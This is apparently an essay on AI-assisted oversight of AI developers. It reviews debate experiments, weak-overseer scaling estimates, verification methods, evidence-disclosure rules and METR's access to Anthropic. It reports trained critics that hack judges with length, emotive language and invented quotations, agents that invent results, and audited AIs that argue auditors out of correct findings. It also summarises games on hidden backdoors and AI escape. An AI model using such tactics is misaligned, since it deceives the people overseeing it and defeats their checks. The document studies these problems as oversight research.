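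These results depended on a word limit for the critic. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces judge hacking unless someone restricts the players.

Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode this, and it learned the same nitpicking as a critic with more combative instructions. An oversight body should therefore not rely on a written promise that an organization's AI is instructed to be truthful if the organization trained it to win.

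Kenton and colleagues also found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. They attribute this to a judge's weaknesses being much the same on every question, whereas each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. If this holds for human judges, an AI that learns what sways inspectors in one case could use it in every later case.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with smaller models and reported a less reassuring result in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. Their critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a longer version of the game, it first agreed that the solution appeared correct and then attacked it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions,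 but the generator's solutions kept improving. With the weaker of two judges, they improved more than they did without a critic.

The generator can improve even while the judge rejects nearly everything, because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem and only their relative rewards matter. If a right solution persuades the judge 10% of the time and a wrong one 2% of the time, the generator still learns to produce right solutions. A company that wants a better generator might accept such a judge, but an oversight panel could not, because it relies on the verdicts. The critic in a hearing would be the overseer's own AI, so if it hacked the judge in this way, the panel would reject true reports.

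Wells and colleagues blame two features of their game: the critic always gains from calling the solution wrong, and it speaks last. The main experiment by Kenton and colleagues had both features, so these features alone cannot explain the different results. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Wells team's model could already solve most of its problems at the start, which left it little to learn except persuasion, and that the team had limited how long the model could reason.

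The length of the critic's turns and the strength of the judge probably mattered too. The critic in the experiment by Wells and colleagues could write several hundred words per turn, and their weaker judge was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Judge hacking developed more slowly with a stronger judge. When Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened their judge, their critic also began to bluff, making up quotations from the solution and falsely accusing the generator of misreading the question. Giving the generator a turn to reply restored most of the lost accuracy, although the generator then began using bold type, capital letters and accusations. The two experiments therefore agree more than their main results suggest. Both used mathematics, where right and wrong are unusually clear, and judge hacking might be worse in a dispute about what counts as training.

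Training debaters to win can make judges more accurate, as Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported for questions about a text in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated training by generating many arguments and choosing the ones that did best with the judge. They found that extra rounds of debate reduced judge hacking where it occurred, and that optimizing the critic as well as the generator added almost nothing. If that holds more widely, an overseer's AI could protect a panel without being specially trained against the organization's AI. The overseer would rarely be able to arrange such training.

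### Talking an AI auditor out of its findings

An oversight body that lets AI judge routine cases must expect the organization to dispute the findings. The essay *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports 150 simulated audits in which one AI defended a decision and another audited it. The cases concerned purchasing, exceptions to access rules and the disclosure of a model's weaknesses. In every case the evidence fell a little short of what the policy required, so a verdict of "compliant" was always wrong.

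The auditor often noticed the gap immediately. The audited AI then replied without new evidence, and in 12% of cases the auditor changed its verdict to compliant, sometimes with caveats. This never happened in the 25 cases where the audited AI had no chance to reply. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence, urgency or a polished explanation as evidence reduced the rate from 12% to 4%. The remaining failures all concerned the disclosure of model weaknesses, and they were concentrated in cases where the audited AI could read the auditor's full reasoning and see exactly which doubt to address.

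These percentages come from a small number of verdicts. The audited AI was also never in the right, so the experiment cannot show whether the reminder makes auditors reject good explanations along with bad ones.

The essay proposes a stricter rule but does not test it. Once the auditor has found that a requirement lacks support, it may change the verdict only if it receives evidence that meets the requirement, or if it withdraws the requirement and explains why. For the training run, a fluent account of the power dip on day 61 would not change the verdict unless the job records came with it. The essay concedes that the rule may be too strict, since a new analysis of old facts can be a good reason to change one's mind. An overseer could also keep the auditor's detailed reasoning private until the organization has submitted its evidence, although a fair procedure would eventually have to disclose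 that reasoning.

Other experiments suggest that AI judges easily change their verdicts when someone argues with them. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and a smaller version of it choose the better of two answers to 100 prompts. The verdicts hardly changed when the researchers asked again. When they argued for the answer the judge had rejected, the judge reversed 49% of its verdicts, and 64% of those reversals were harmful. Claims that outside experts disagreed worked better than actual reasons.

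In a separate test, Dutta and Moharir argued for an answer regardless of which one the judge had preferred. The judges changed 19% of their verdicts but moved towards the recommended answer no more than they did after a neutral request to reconsider, so the pressure seems to have unsettled them more than it persuaded them. Both models are now old, but *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine AI judges on 14 tasks and found that none consistently either kept its verdicts under pressure or improved them. An oversight body that checks its AI judge only by asking the same question twice would miss this weakness.

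### Rules for a hearing

Rules on length, order, quotation and how judges read the debate could limit these tactics. Researchers have tested some of these rules, mostly on AI judges.

Length limits have the best support. They worked against the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained and, combined with a speed limit, against the AI persuader that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. Neither experiment quite tested equal limits for two opposing AI debaters, since Kenton and colleagues restricted the critic but not the original solution. Equal limits may be unfair to the honest side, because refuting a claim about chip utilization can take more words than making it. Kenton and colleagues admit that their limit kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. Adding rounds of short speeches may be a better compromise than allowing longer speeches. Any limit should also cover the annexes,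 because otherwise the organization will move its argument there.

The limits must leave room for evidence, because most wrong verdicts in earlier debates had little to do with clever rhetoric. Khan and colleagues examined debates that people had misjudged and attributed 67% of the errors to poor quotations by the honest debater. Michael and colleagues found that in 38% of the misjudged human debates, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest side, in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, and in 13% the judge had gone by superficial style. Style might matter more against debaters trained to exploit it. Requiring judges to wait until both sides have replied at least once would have almost no downside.

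Studies disagree about whether speaking first or second helps a debater. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, and the truthful side opened in the two that people found easiest, so the difference could be due to either order or difficulty. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), which used AI models as judges, found a significant advantage for the second debater.

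A fixed order stops the parties from manoeuvring for a better position, but any advantage still goes to whoever has that position. An organization that files its report first and has a right of final reply has both the first and the last word. It would be safer for both sides to submit each round's statements at the same time, and for half the panel to read one side first and half the other. Carro and colleagues took similar precautions in their experiments, but did not measure how much these affected people's accuracy.

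Quotations are easier to control because a clerk or a simple program can confirm that every quoted line appears in the records. This check would have exposed the quotations invented by the critic facing a weakened judge. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about the experiments with hidden stories, explains that debaters could use certified quotes, which gave the judge "some ground truth". However, a quotation can match the records exactly and still be misleading.

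Nobody has yet tested whether training judges to look for contradictions helps. The eight people who looked for them in the detective experiment had no such training, and may simply have been careful readers. Liu and colleagues suggest a checklist that makes judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide, and they note that similar aids have made court judges' decisions more consistent. But a checklist could also lead every member of a panel to overlook the same thing, and the panel would then lose the diversity that would protect it from a debater who has studied its weaknesses.

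## How much weaker than the organization's AI can the overseer's AI be?

The two sides in an inspection will rarely be as evenly matched as the debaters in most experiments. The overseer's AI may be a model the organization stopped using a year ago, or one small enough to run on the overseer's own computers, while the organization can use its strongest system, even an unreleased one. In simulations, weak wardens did nearly as well as strong ones, but a warden only has to notice pressure in a conversation. A debater has to find the false record or the bad step in an argument and defend its finding against an opponent that may argue better.

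### Ratings and odds

Researchers often describe such gaps with Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If player A has rating *a* and player B has rating *b*, A's expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*) / 400))

When A is 400 points behind, the exponent is 1 and A's chance of winning is 1/11, or about 9%. A player 100 points behind should win about 36% of games, and one 200 points behind about 24%.

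Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used this formula to estimate how often a weaker AI can oversee a stronger one. They had language models play four games in which one side, the guard, tries to catch or stop the other. They rated each model separately as a guard and as an opponent, then compared these ratings with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public chatbot leaderboard.

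They expected skill at a game to rise with general ability only within a certain range. A model below that range cannot play at all, and a model above it gains nothing from extra ability. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw. A 400-point gap in general ability can therefore mean a larger or smaller gap in skill at a particular game.

| Game | The guard's task | Guard's estimated success at a 400-point general gap (%) |
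|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the one hidden enemy among them | 13.5 |
| Debate | A judge must pick the right answer after two debaters argue | 51.7 |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0 |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played AI company | 9.4 |

At this gap, the judge in the debate game is right 51.7% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin, though still far better than the guard's results in the other games. The guard in debate is the judge, so this result doesn't measure how well a weak debater would do against a strong one, and the overseer's AI is likely to be the weak debater.

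The more hopeful finding about debate is that, on three of four sets of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On the fourth set, greater capability made little difference for judges or debaters. Each set had only 20 questions.

All the estimates in the table are extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest models tested were only 274 points apart. This matters a lot for the backdoor game, where even the strongest attackers tested did not clearly win more than half of their games against the weakest guards. Stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Guards were no worse at spotting working backdoors when a more capable model had written them. If that continued, the attackers' advantage would stop growing once all their backdoors worked, and the 10% estimate would be too pessimistic. But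 these backdoors were often obvious to people, and an organization hiding something in its own code would have many files to hide it in.

### Chains of overseers

The success rates in the table already assume the best available plan, which may be a chain of guards in which every check has to succeed. A trusted model first checks a slightly stronger one. If the check succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted guard for the next one, and so on up to the model the overseer cares about.

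Suppose guards have a 400-point advantage in a game against opponents of equal general ability, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. Against an opponent 800 points more capable, a guard is 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. If the 800-point gap is split into four steps of 200 points, the guard at each step is 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time. The chance that the guards win all four is 0.76⁴, or about 33%.

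A chain of checks is less likely to succeed than a single check if guards have no such advantage. Across a 400-point gap, a single check succeeds 9% of the time. If the gap is split into two 200-point steps, each check succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only about 6%.

Engels and colleagues found that even with the best number of steps, success generally declines as the gap widens. In the debate game, it settles near 50%, the rate expected by chance. They calculated these results from individual games without running a chain, and they warn that mistakes at different steps may be related.

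An oversight body could use the idea by having an older model it trusts examine a newer one before adopting the newer one as an advisor. But a mistake early in the chain would leave an untrustworthy model doing the later checks.

### How much the truth is worth

The Elo formula doesn't account for which side is right, but being right helps a debater. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues held a tournament between 20 AI debaters of different strengths and rated each one separately for arguing correct and incorrect answers. Debaters had higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer.

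Suppose arguing for the truth adds 200 points to either side's strength. If the overseer's AI is 400 points weaker on average but is arguing for the truth, the effective gap is 200 points, and its chance of winning rises from 9% to 24%. For an even chance, arguing for the truth would have to add 400 points.

In Khan and colleagues' tournament, the advantage of arguing for the correct answer was larger for more persuasive debaters. Having to defend a false report might therefore handicap an organization's AI more than it would a weaker one. However, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of tasks and found no such clear trend, although all five debaters did better when they argued for the correct answer.

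Belief may matter as well as truth. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* found that models argue better for what they already believe. An overseer's AI would normally say what it believes, while the organization's AI might have to argue against its own view. The same experiments rated OpenAI's o3 above the three other models tested, with a better than 60% chance of beating each. Claude Sonnet 4 was about 66 points ahead of GPT-4o, giving it a 59% chance of winning. These gaps between real debaters are much smaller than 400 points.

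Even so, telling the truth may not make up for a debater's lack of skill. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* predicts that stronger debaters will win even some debates in which the situation favours their weaker opponent. The two tournaments don't settle whether truthfulness would be enough in an inspection, because their judges were AI models. A better test would have people judge debates between a weaker truthful AI and a stronger untruthful one.

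### Weak judges and useful critics

An overseer might also want a weaker AI to judge debates. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people correct their mistakes but did not help weaker AI judges. Most of the other evidence on weak AI judges comes from questions with definite answers, so researchers can measure how often a judge was right.

The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues covered nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science, with 128 questions each. Two copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but the consultant defended a wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy easy to beat. When the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, judges were also more accurate after debate than when they answered directly, except for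 the weakest judge, Gemma 7B.

Without that information gap, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made both the weakest judge and the strongest one less accurate. The strongest judge was as capable as the debaters, so their arguments added little, and the weakest probably could not follow them.

Kenton and colleagues also read 12 logic debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. In 11, the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use it. An overseer's AI could therefore find the problem and still lose the argument because whoever decides cannot follow the explanation.

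More recent experiments show more clearly when a critic is useful. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave judges the whole problem and an answer that a stronger model proposed and argued for. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed. The comparison condition had no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples.

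They scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone: debater, judge (%) | Gain from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5, 28.8 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5, 12.5 | 14.0 |
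| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7, 65.2 | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7, 59.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2, 52.0 | −0.2 |

The last two differences could be due to chance. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable estimate.

In these results, whether the judge benefited depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was not meaningfully better at this. The difference in problem-solving ability does not explain the results, because it was almost the same for the larger Qwen pair (8.5 points) as for the gpt-oss pair (8.7), yet only the Qwen judge benefited.

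Those two judges also did less of their own checking when a critic was present. In the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself 67–82% of the time without a critic but only 16–31% of the time with one, when it mostly summarized what each side had said. The three judges that benefited from a critic kept checking answers themselves. With a critic, they approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before, which is the improvement an overseer most needs.

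The critic's opening statement accounted for the whole gain, and judges reached the same verdict with or without the later replies at least 94% of the time. However, these critics had not been trained to win, and a panel would need a reply more if the critic might be bluffing.

An overseer's AI may therefore be useful without being as capable as the organization's. It has to be better than the panel at recognizing false reports, and the panel has to check what it says. But the critic in these experiments was as capable as the model it criticized. The judges who benefited also scored within about 3 points of the critic, so they gained little beyond the critic's skill. A critic that misses most of a stronger model's errors could not help judges much.

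### When the two AIs look for the answer together

Debate forces each AI to keep defending its side even if it becomes convinced that the other is right. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let the AIs change their minds. In their procedure, two models that disagree read each other's arguments and identify the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue for up to five turns, and then a weaker judge reads the exchange and decides.

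They tested this on 620 very hard multiple-choice questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. The results below are averages over two pairs of models, two weak judges and three sets of questions.

| Who decides, and with what help | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6 |
| Weak judge after a debate | 49.2 |
| Weak judge after separate advice from both models | 57.0 |
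| Weak judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1 |
| The better of the two models alone | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points, and debate did no better than picking one of the two answers at random. Always accepting the better model's first answer would have done slightly better than disagreement resolution, if the judge had known which model was better.

The judge made little difference. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. That judge therefore almost never noticed when both models settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. With stronger judges, debate did about 3 to 4 points better than disagreement resolution.

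This procedure would be risky if the overseer's AI used it with a stronger AI that works for the organization. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honestly looking for the answer, but a model defending a false report has no reason to give way. The overseer's AI might give way too easily. In one pair, GPT-4o was right less often than Claude Sonnet 4 and far more likely to change its answer. The published figures imply that GPT-4o gave up its answer almost as often when it was right (about 86% of turns) as when it was wrong (about 87%). After discussion, this pair led the judge to the right answer 56.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for Claude alone.

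An oversight body could use disagreement resolution more safely between two AIs of its own, ideally from different developers. It could also ask the organization's AI and its own AI only to identify the crux of their disagreement, without having to agree on the answer. For example, they could submit a joint statement that their disagreement about the training run comes down to whether job 118 was a test. The panel would then know what to investigate.

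### Where checking is easier than producing

A weaker AI can check a stronger one's answers when checking them takes much less skill than finding them, as with the factors of a large number. Elasky and colleagues found a smaller gap between solving and checking, with models that solved 60–74% of problems scoring 76–91% when they judged a proposed solution.

This advantage shrinks when checking an answer means solving the problem again. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check each other's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. On the hardest quarter of problems, many rejections of correct answers happened because the checker had worked out its own answer, got it wrong and relied on it.

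Stronger models' mistakes were also harder to catch. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from a weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors, while strong models tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it, so the rest looked sound. This may be the most worrying result on capability gaps for an overseer, because a false report by a very capable AI would probably contain few obvious errors.

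GPT-4o was only a little more useful than a much smaller model at checking answers to the hardest problems and answers from strong models. An overseer that spent heavily to narrow the gap between its AI and the organization's could still miss most of the errors that matter.

A checker from a different developer sometimes helps as much as a stronger one. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a same-sized model from another developer flagged wrong answers on a multiple-choice knowledge test as well as a much stronger model did. On open-ended trivia questions, the stronger checker did better, presumably because it had learned facts that the weaker one hadn't.

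Weak checkers get their best results when ordinary software does most of the checking. In *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model translated instructions into precise rules and extracted the relevant facts from a record of an AI agent's actions. A program then proved whether the facts satisfied the rules. In the paper's example, an agent must book a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent spends $750 but books the hotel from 15 March, although the flight lands on the 16th. A language model might overlook the mismatch, but the program will catch it if it has the right dates.

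They tested this on agents that sometimes invented results instead of admitting failure. Ordinary AI judges were right 78–85% of the time about a small agent and 62–71% about one with ten times as many parameters. With the formal method, accuracy stayed at 91–96%, even when the judge was the smallest model. The program also ignores the agent's explanations, so persuasive wording does not affect its result.

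Results were weaker on two other tests, covering unsafe behaviour and complicated consumer requests, where accuracy ranged from 64% to 84% even with a strong model as the judge. Most remaining errors came from the language model, which misunderstood a requirement or extracted the wrong fact. The answer key was the majority verdict of three leading AI models, so it may contain mistakes that they share.

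In the dispute over the training run, a program can add up all 1,000 records and compare the total with the cap, and it is as reliable when a poor overseer runs it as when a rich organization does. However, the program cannot determine whether a job counts as training, and its result proves nothing if the records are false.

Several weak checks can also combine into a strong one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person accepts a stronger AI's claim only if it passes a series of checks, however convincing the AI sounds. Suppose a false claim has at most a 30% chance of passing each check, even allowing for the person's mistakes. If the checks are independent, the claim has at most about a 0.2% chance of passing five of them. The 30% limit is hard to establish, however, and an opponent that knows the checks in advance could prepare a claim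 that passes them all.

### An overseer several months behind

The models that Engels and colleagues tested allow a rough conversion from months to rating points. Google's Gemini Pro, from late 2023, was rated 246 points below the version of ChatGPT they used in early 2025. At that pace, an overseer with a six-month-old model would be about 100 points behind and would win about 36% of ordinary games, or more if it is arguing for the truth. This estimate is crude, because Gemini Pro was not the best model of its day and the pace may be different now. Still, it suggests that a lag of a few months is a much smaller handicap than the 400-point gap in the headline results.

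The kind of dispute probably matters more than how many months the overseer's AI lags behind the organization's. A year-old model can add up the logs, check quotations against the records and detect that two annexes give different dates. It is at a serious disadvantage if the organization's AI produces a long technical argument that 200 jobs were only tests, or if someone has hidden a second purpose in the training code.

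An oversight body can therefore make up for some of its AI's weakness by setting rules for how the organization presents its case. It could require the organization to list the entries behind every total and cite a written rule for every exemption, and it could treat any claim its own AI cannot check as unproven. This would protect it from clever arguments, but it would also leave some true reports unproven. The further its AI lags behind the organization's, the more true reports it would have to send back or pass to human experts.

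Before relying on its AI, the overseer should measure how many false reports the AI catches when a model as strong as the organization's writes them. Tests using errors from older models would be easier to arrange, but those errors are easier to catch, so the results could badly overstate the AI's ability.

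## What evidence must the organization hand over?

In the debate experiments with hidden stories, both debaters could read the whole story but the judge could not. In an inspection, the organization writes and stores the training logs and chooses which ones to show, so the overseer's AI may know little more than the panel does.

Suppose the training run stayed under the cap only if job 118 was a test. A log shows whether the job's results went into the finished model. If both AIs can read this log, the overseer's AI can quote the decisive line and the panel can check it. If only the organization's AI can read it, that AI can quote a summary in which an engineer calls the job a test. The overseer's AI can then only reply that the finished model seems too capable for the reported computation, and the panel will probably believe the quotation.

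A more capable opponent would have the same problem. Without the log, it sees the same documents whether the report is true or false, so it would make the same speech in either case, and that speech can't help the panel decide which is true. But the opponent can still demand the log, and the panel can draw a conclusion if the organization refuses.

### What a refusal reveals

Economists have worked out when refusing to hand over evidence reveals the answer. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies parties who can withhold evidence but cannot forge it.

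Suppose the chips' average speed could have been 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70% of their peak, all equally likely, and the organization has a log that proves which. The faster the panel thinks the chips ran, the tougher its inspection will be. If every organization withheld its log, the panel would guess 50%, so an organization at 30% or 40% would do better to show its log. The panel would then assume that any organization withholding its log ran at 50, 60 or 70%, which averages 60%, so an organization at 50% would show its log too. That would raise the average for the rest to 65%, so an organization at 60% would also show its log. Only an organization at 70% gains nothing by showing its log, so the panel can conclude that an organization that withholds its log broke the cap.

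For this to work, the organization must have the log and be able to show it without expense or other burden, and the panel must know that the organization has it. The panel must also know what the organization wants and assume the worst if the organization withholds the log. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that under these conditions the panel may not need a second party.

The result changes if honest organizations sometimes have nothing to show. Suppose 80 of 100 organizations kept their runs under the cap and 20 broke it, and accidents destroyed the logs of 30% of each group. The 56 compliant organizations that still have logs show them, and the 14 offenders that still have logs do not. The panel then faces 44 silent organizations, of which 24 complied and 20 did not. If it treated silence as proof of a breach, it would be wrong more often than right. Commercial secrecy has the same effect,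 because it gives an honest organization a reason to stay silent.

People also tend to be too trusting when information is withheld. In the laboratory experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants became suspicious enough only after repeated feedback, which panels rarely get.

### What an opponent adds

If a panel isn't suspicious of missing evidence, an opposing party can still reveal it. Milgrom and Roberts show that even a naive decision-maker can reach the right answer if the parties' interests are opposed enough that someone who holds the missing evidence always gains by revealing it. If both AIs have the log for job 118, one of them will want to show it, whatever it contains. If the overseer's AI doesn't have the log, the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone will reveal it.

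*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) studies a different situation, in which the parties choose what to investigate before anyone knows the result. Suppose 60 of 100 runs comply, and the panel approves a run only if it is at least 80% sure that the run complies. An organization that designs the only test could choose one that passes all 60 compliant runs and 15 of the 40 others. The panel would be exactly 80% sure about each pass (60/75), so it would approve all 75, including 15 that broke the cap. It would do so even though nobody lied and it knew how the test was designed.

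An overseer's AI with a more accurate test could examine those 75 passes and expose the 15. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition is guaranteed to produce at least as much information as collusion, whatever the parties want, only if each party can bring about any more informative outcome by itself. An overseer's AI that can run only the tests the organization permits does not meet this condition. An overseer therefore needs the right to run its own tests as well as to read the organization's results.

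The panel can also discourage the organization from withholding records by counting each missing one as if the chips had run at full speed. If the organization shows 900 of the 1,000 records at 40% of peak speed and has lost the other 100, the total cannot exceed about 8.0 × 10²⁵ operations, so the run complied. The organization could lose up to 297 records and still prove compliance. A few accidental losses would do little harm to an honest organization, and no organization could gain by hiding a bad record.

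This rule fails if the panel doesn't know that a record exists, for example because the organization never disclosed that it used a second data centre. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a principle for records of important decisions that would help here. It lets the contents of a record be kept secret, but never its existence.

### Lawyers who may read secret evidence

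Courts have faced a similar problem with national security evidence. The British Parliament created special advocates in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights found in *Chahal v United Kingdom* that a man facing deportation had no effective way to challenge the secret case against him. A 2013 law extended closed hearings to ordinary civil claims.

A special advocate is a lawyer with security clearance who represents someone the court has shut out of part of a case. The advocate talks to that person and reads the open evidence before reading the secret evidence. After that, the advocate generally needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the person. In the closed hearing, the advocate can question the government's witnesses and argue that the government should disclose more. The judge sees both the open and the secret evidence.

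This has sometimes exposed serious errors. In 2006, a special advocate who happened to be acting in two cases noticed that the government's claims about the same false passport were inconsistent between them. Two separate advocates would probably have missed the inconsistency. An AI advisor that kept its knowledge from one inspection to the next could look for such contradictions routinely.

The arrangement's main weakness is that the advocate can't ask the one person who might have an innocent explanation. In 2009, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that terrorism suspects whose movements were restricted by control orders must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates effectively. Special advocates have been among the harshest critics of the procedure. Responding to the government's 2011 plan to extend closed hearings, they called it inherently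 unfair and complained that the government disclosed material late, that they had no practical way to call their own witnesses, and that even the secret documents they received increasingly had parts blacked out.

The United States uses outside advocates less often. Its Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court normally hears only from the government. Since 2015, the court has had to keep a list of at least five outside advisers and appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. In 2018, after such advisers argued against the government, the court found the FBI's rules for searching intercepted communications inadequate. The FBI later had to write down its reasons before viewing the contents of certain communications involving Americans.

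The advisers were not involved in the court's best-known failure. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. An outside advocate might not have found them by reading the applications alone, because the documents that contradicted the applications were in the FBI's files. In 2020, the Senate voted 77 to 19 to strengthen the advisers' role and their access to evidence, but the bill did not become law.

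No one has measured how much either system improves accuracy, because the right answers in secret cases are rarely known. Experience with both suggests that an advocate needs the underlying files as well as the documents the government chose to submit. An overseer's AI would also need to be able to consult outside specialists after reading secret records, which special advocates have difficulty doing. It could keep its questions general, for example by asking an engineer what kinds of job produce a certain pattern of power use without saying whose job it was.

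### What METR saw at Anthropic

The fullest recent example of access to an AI company comes from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time on the assessment for eleven weeks. It interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free.

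That amounts to about half a year of one person's work. By comparison, in 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest banking groups. But METR saw material that outsiders rarely see. Its list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes the computing power used for different kinds of training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

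METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The range is wide partly because the answer depends on how one analyses the data. The main measure, Anthropic's own version of a public index of model capabilities, gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable choices gave 1.1 to 2.9. Two debaters could therefore argue for very different answers from the same records, and a panel would need to see why each had made its choices.

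Readers of the published assessment cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR as controlling its methods and conclusions while Anthropic controlled the evidence.

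These redactions are only weak evidence that the company is hiding bad news, because an honest company would also want to keep its research methods from competitors. METR's table at least shows readers where passages are missing.

An earlier report shows how much difference private access can make. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had greatly increased research speed but had not doubled it. The private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. An advisor that read only the public report could not have known how close the figure was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe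 from Anthropic's July models was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Even so, METR's access had gaps. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and Brinsa notes that METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. The assessment therefore relied on the company's records and staff. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had drawn on redacted and unredacted drafts. METR said the practices used in that review would not hold up against a developer trying to game it. Access on a company's own terms may be enough to check an honest company, but overseers need more access when they suspect the company is hiding something.

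### A parliamentary committee asks for the evidence

In November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for METR's full assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December. White wrote that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

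Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day. He granted that there was a case for keeping the material from the public, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

The dispute depends largely on who gets the evidence. White describes harm from competitors reading it, and a confidential copy for the committee would create that risk only if someone leaked it. A committee that could read the assessment securely would therefore have a stronger claim to it. But it would also need technical help, since METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Without an advisor, the committee might have little choice but to accept the interpretation of the last expert it consulted.

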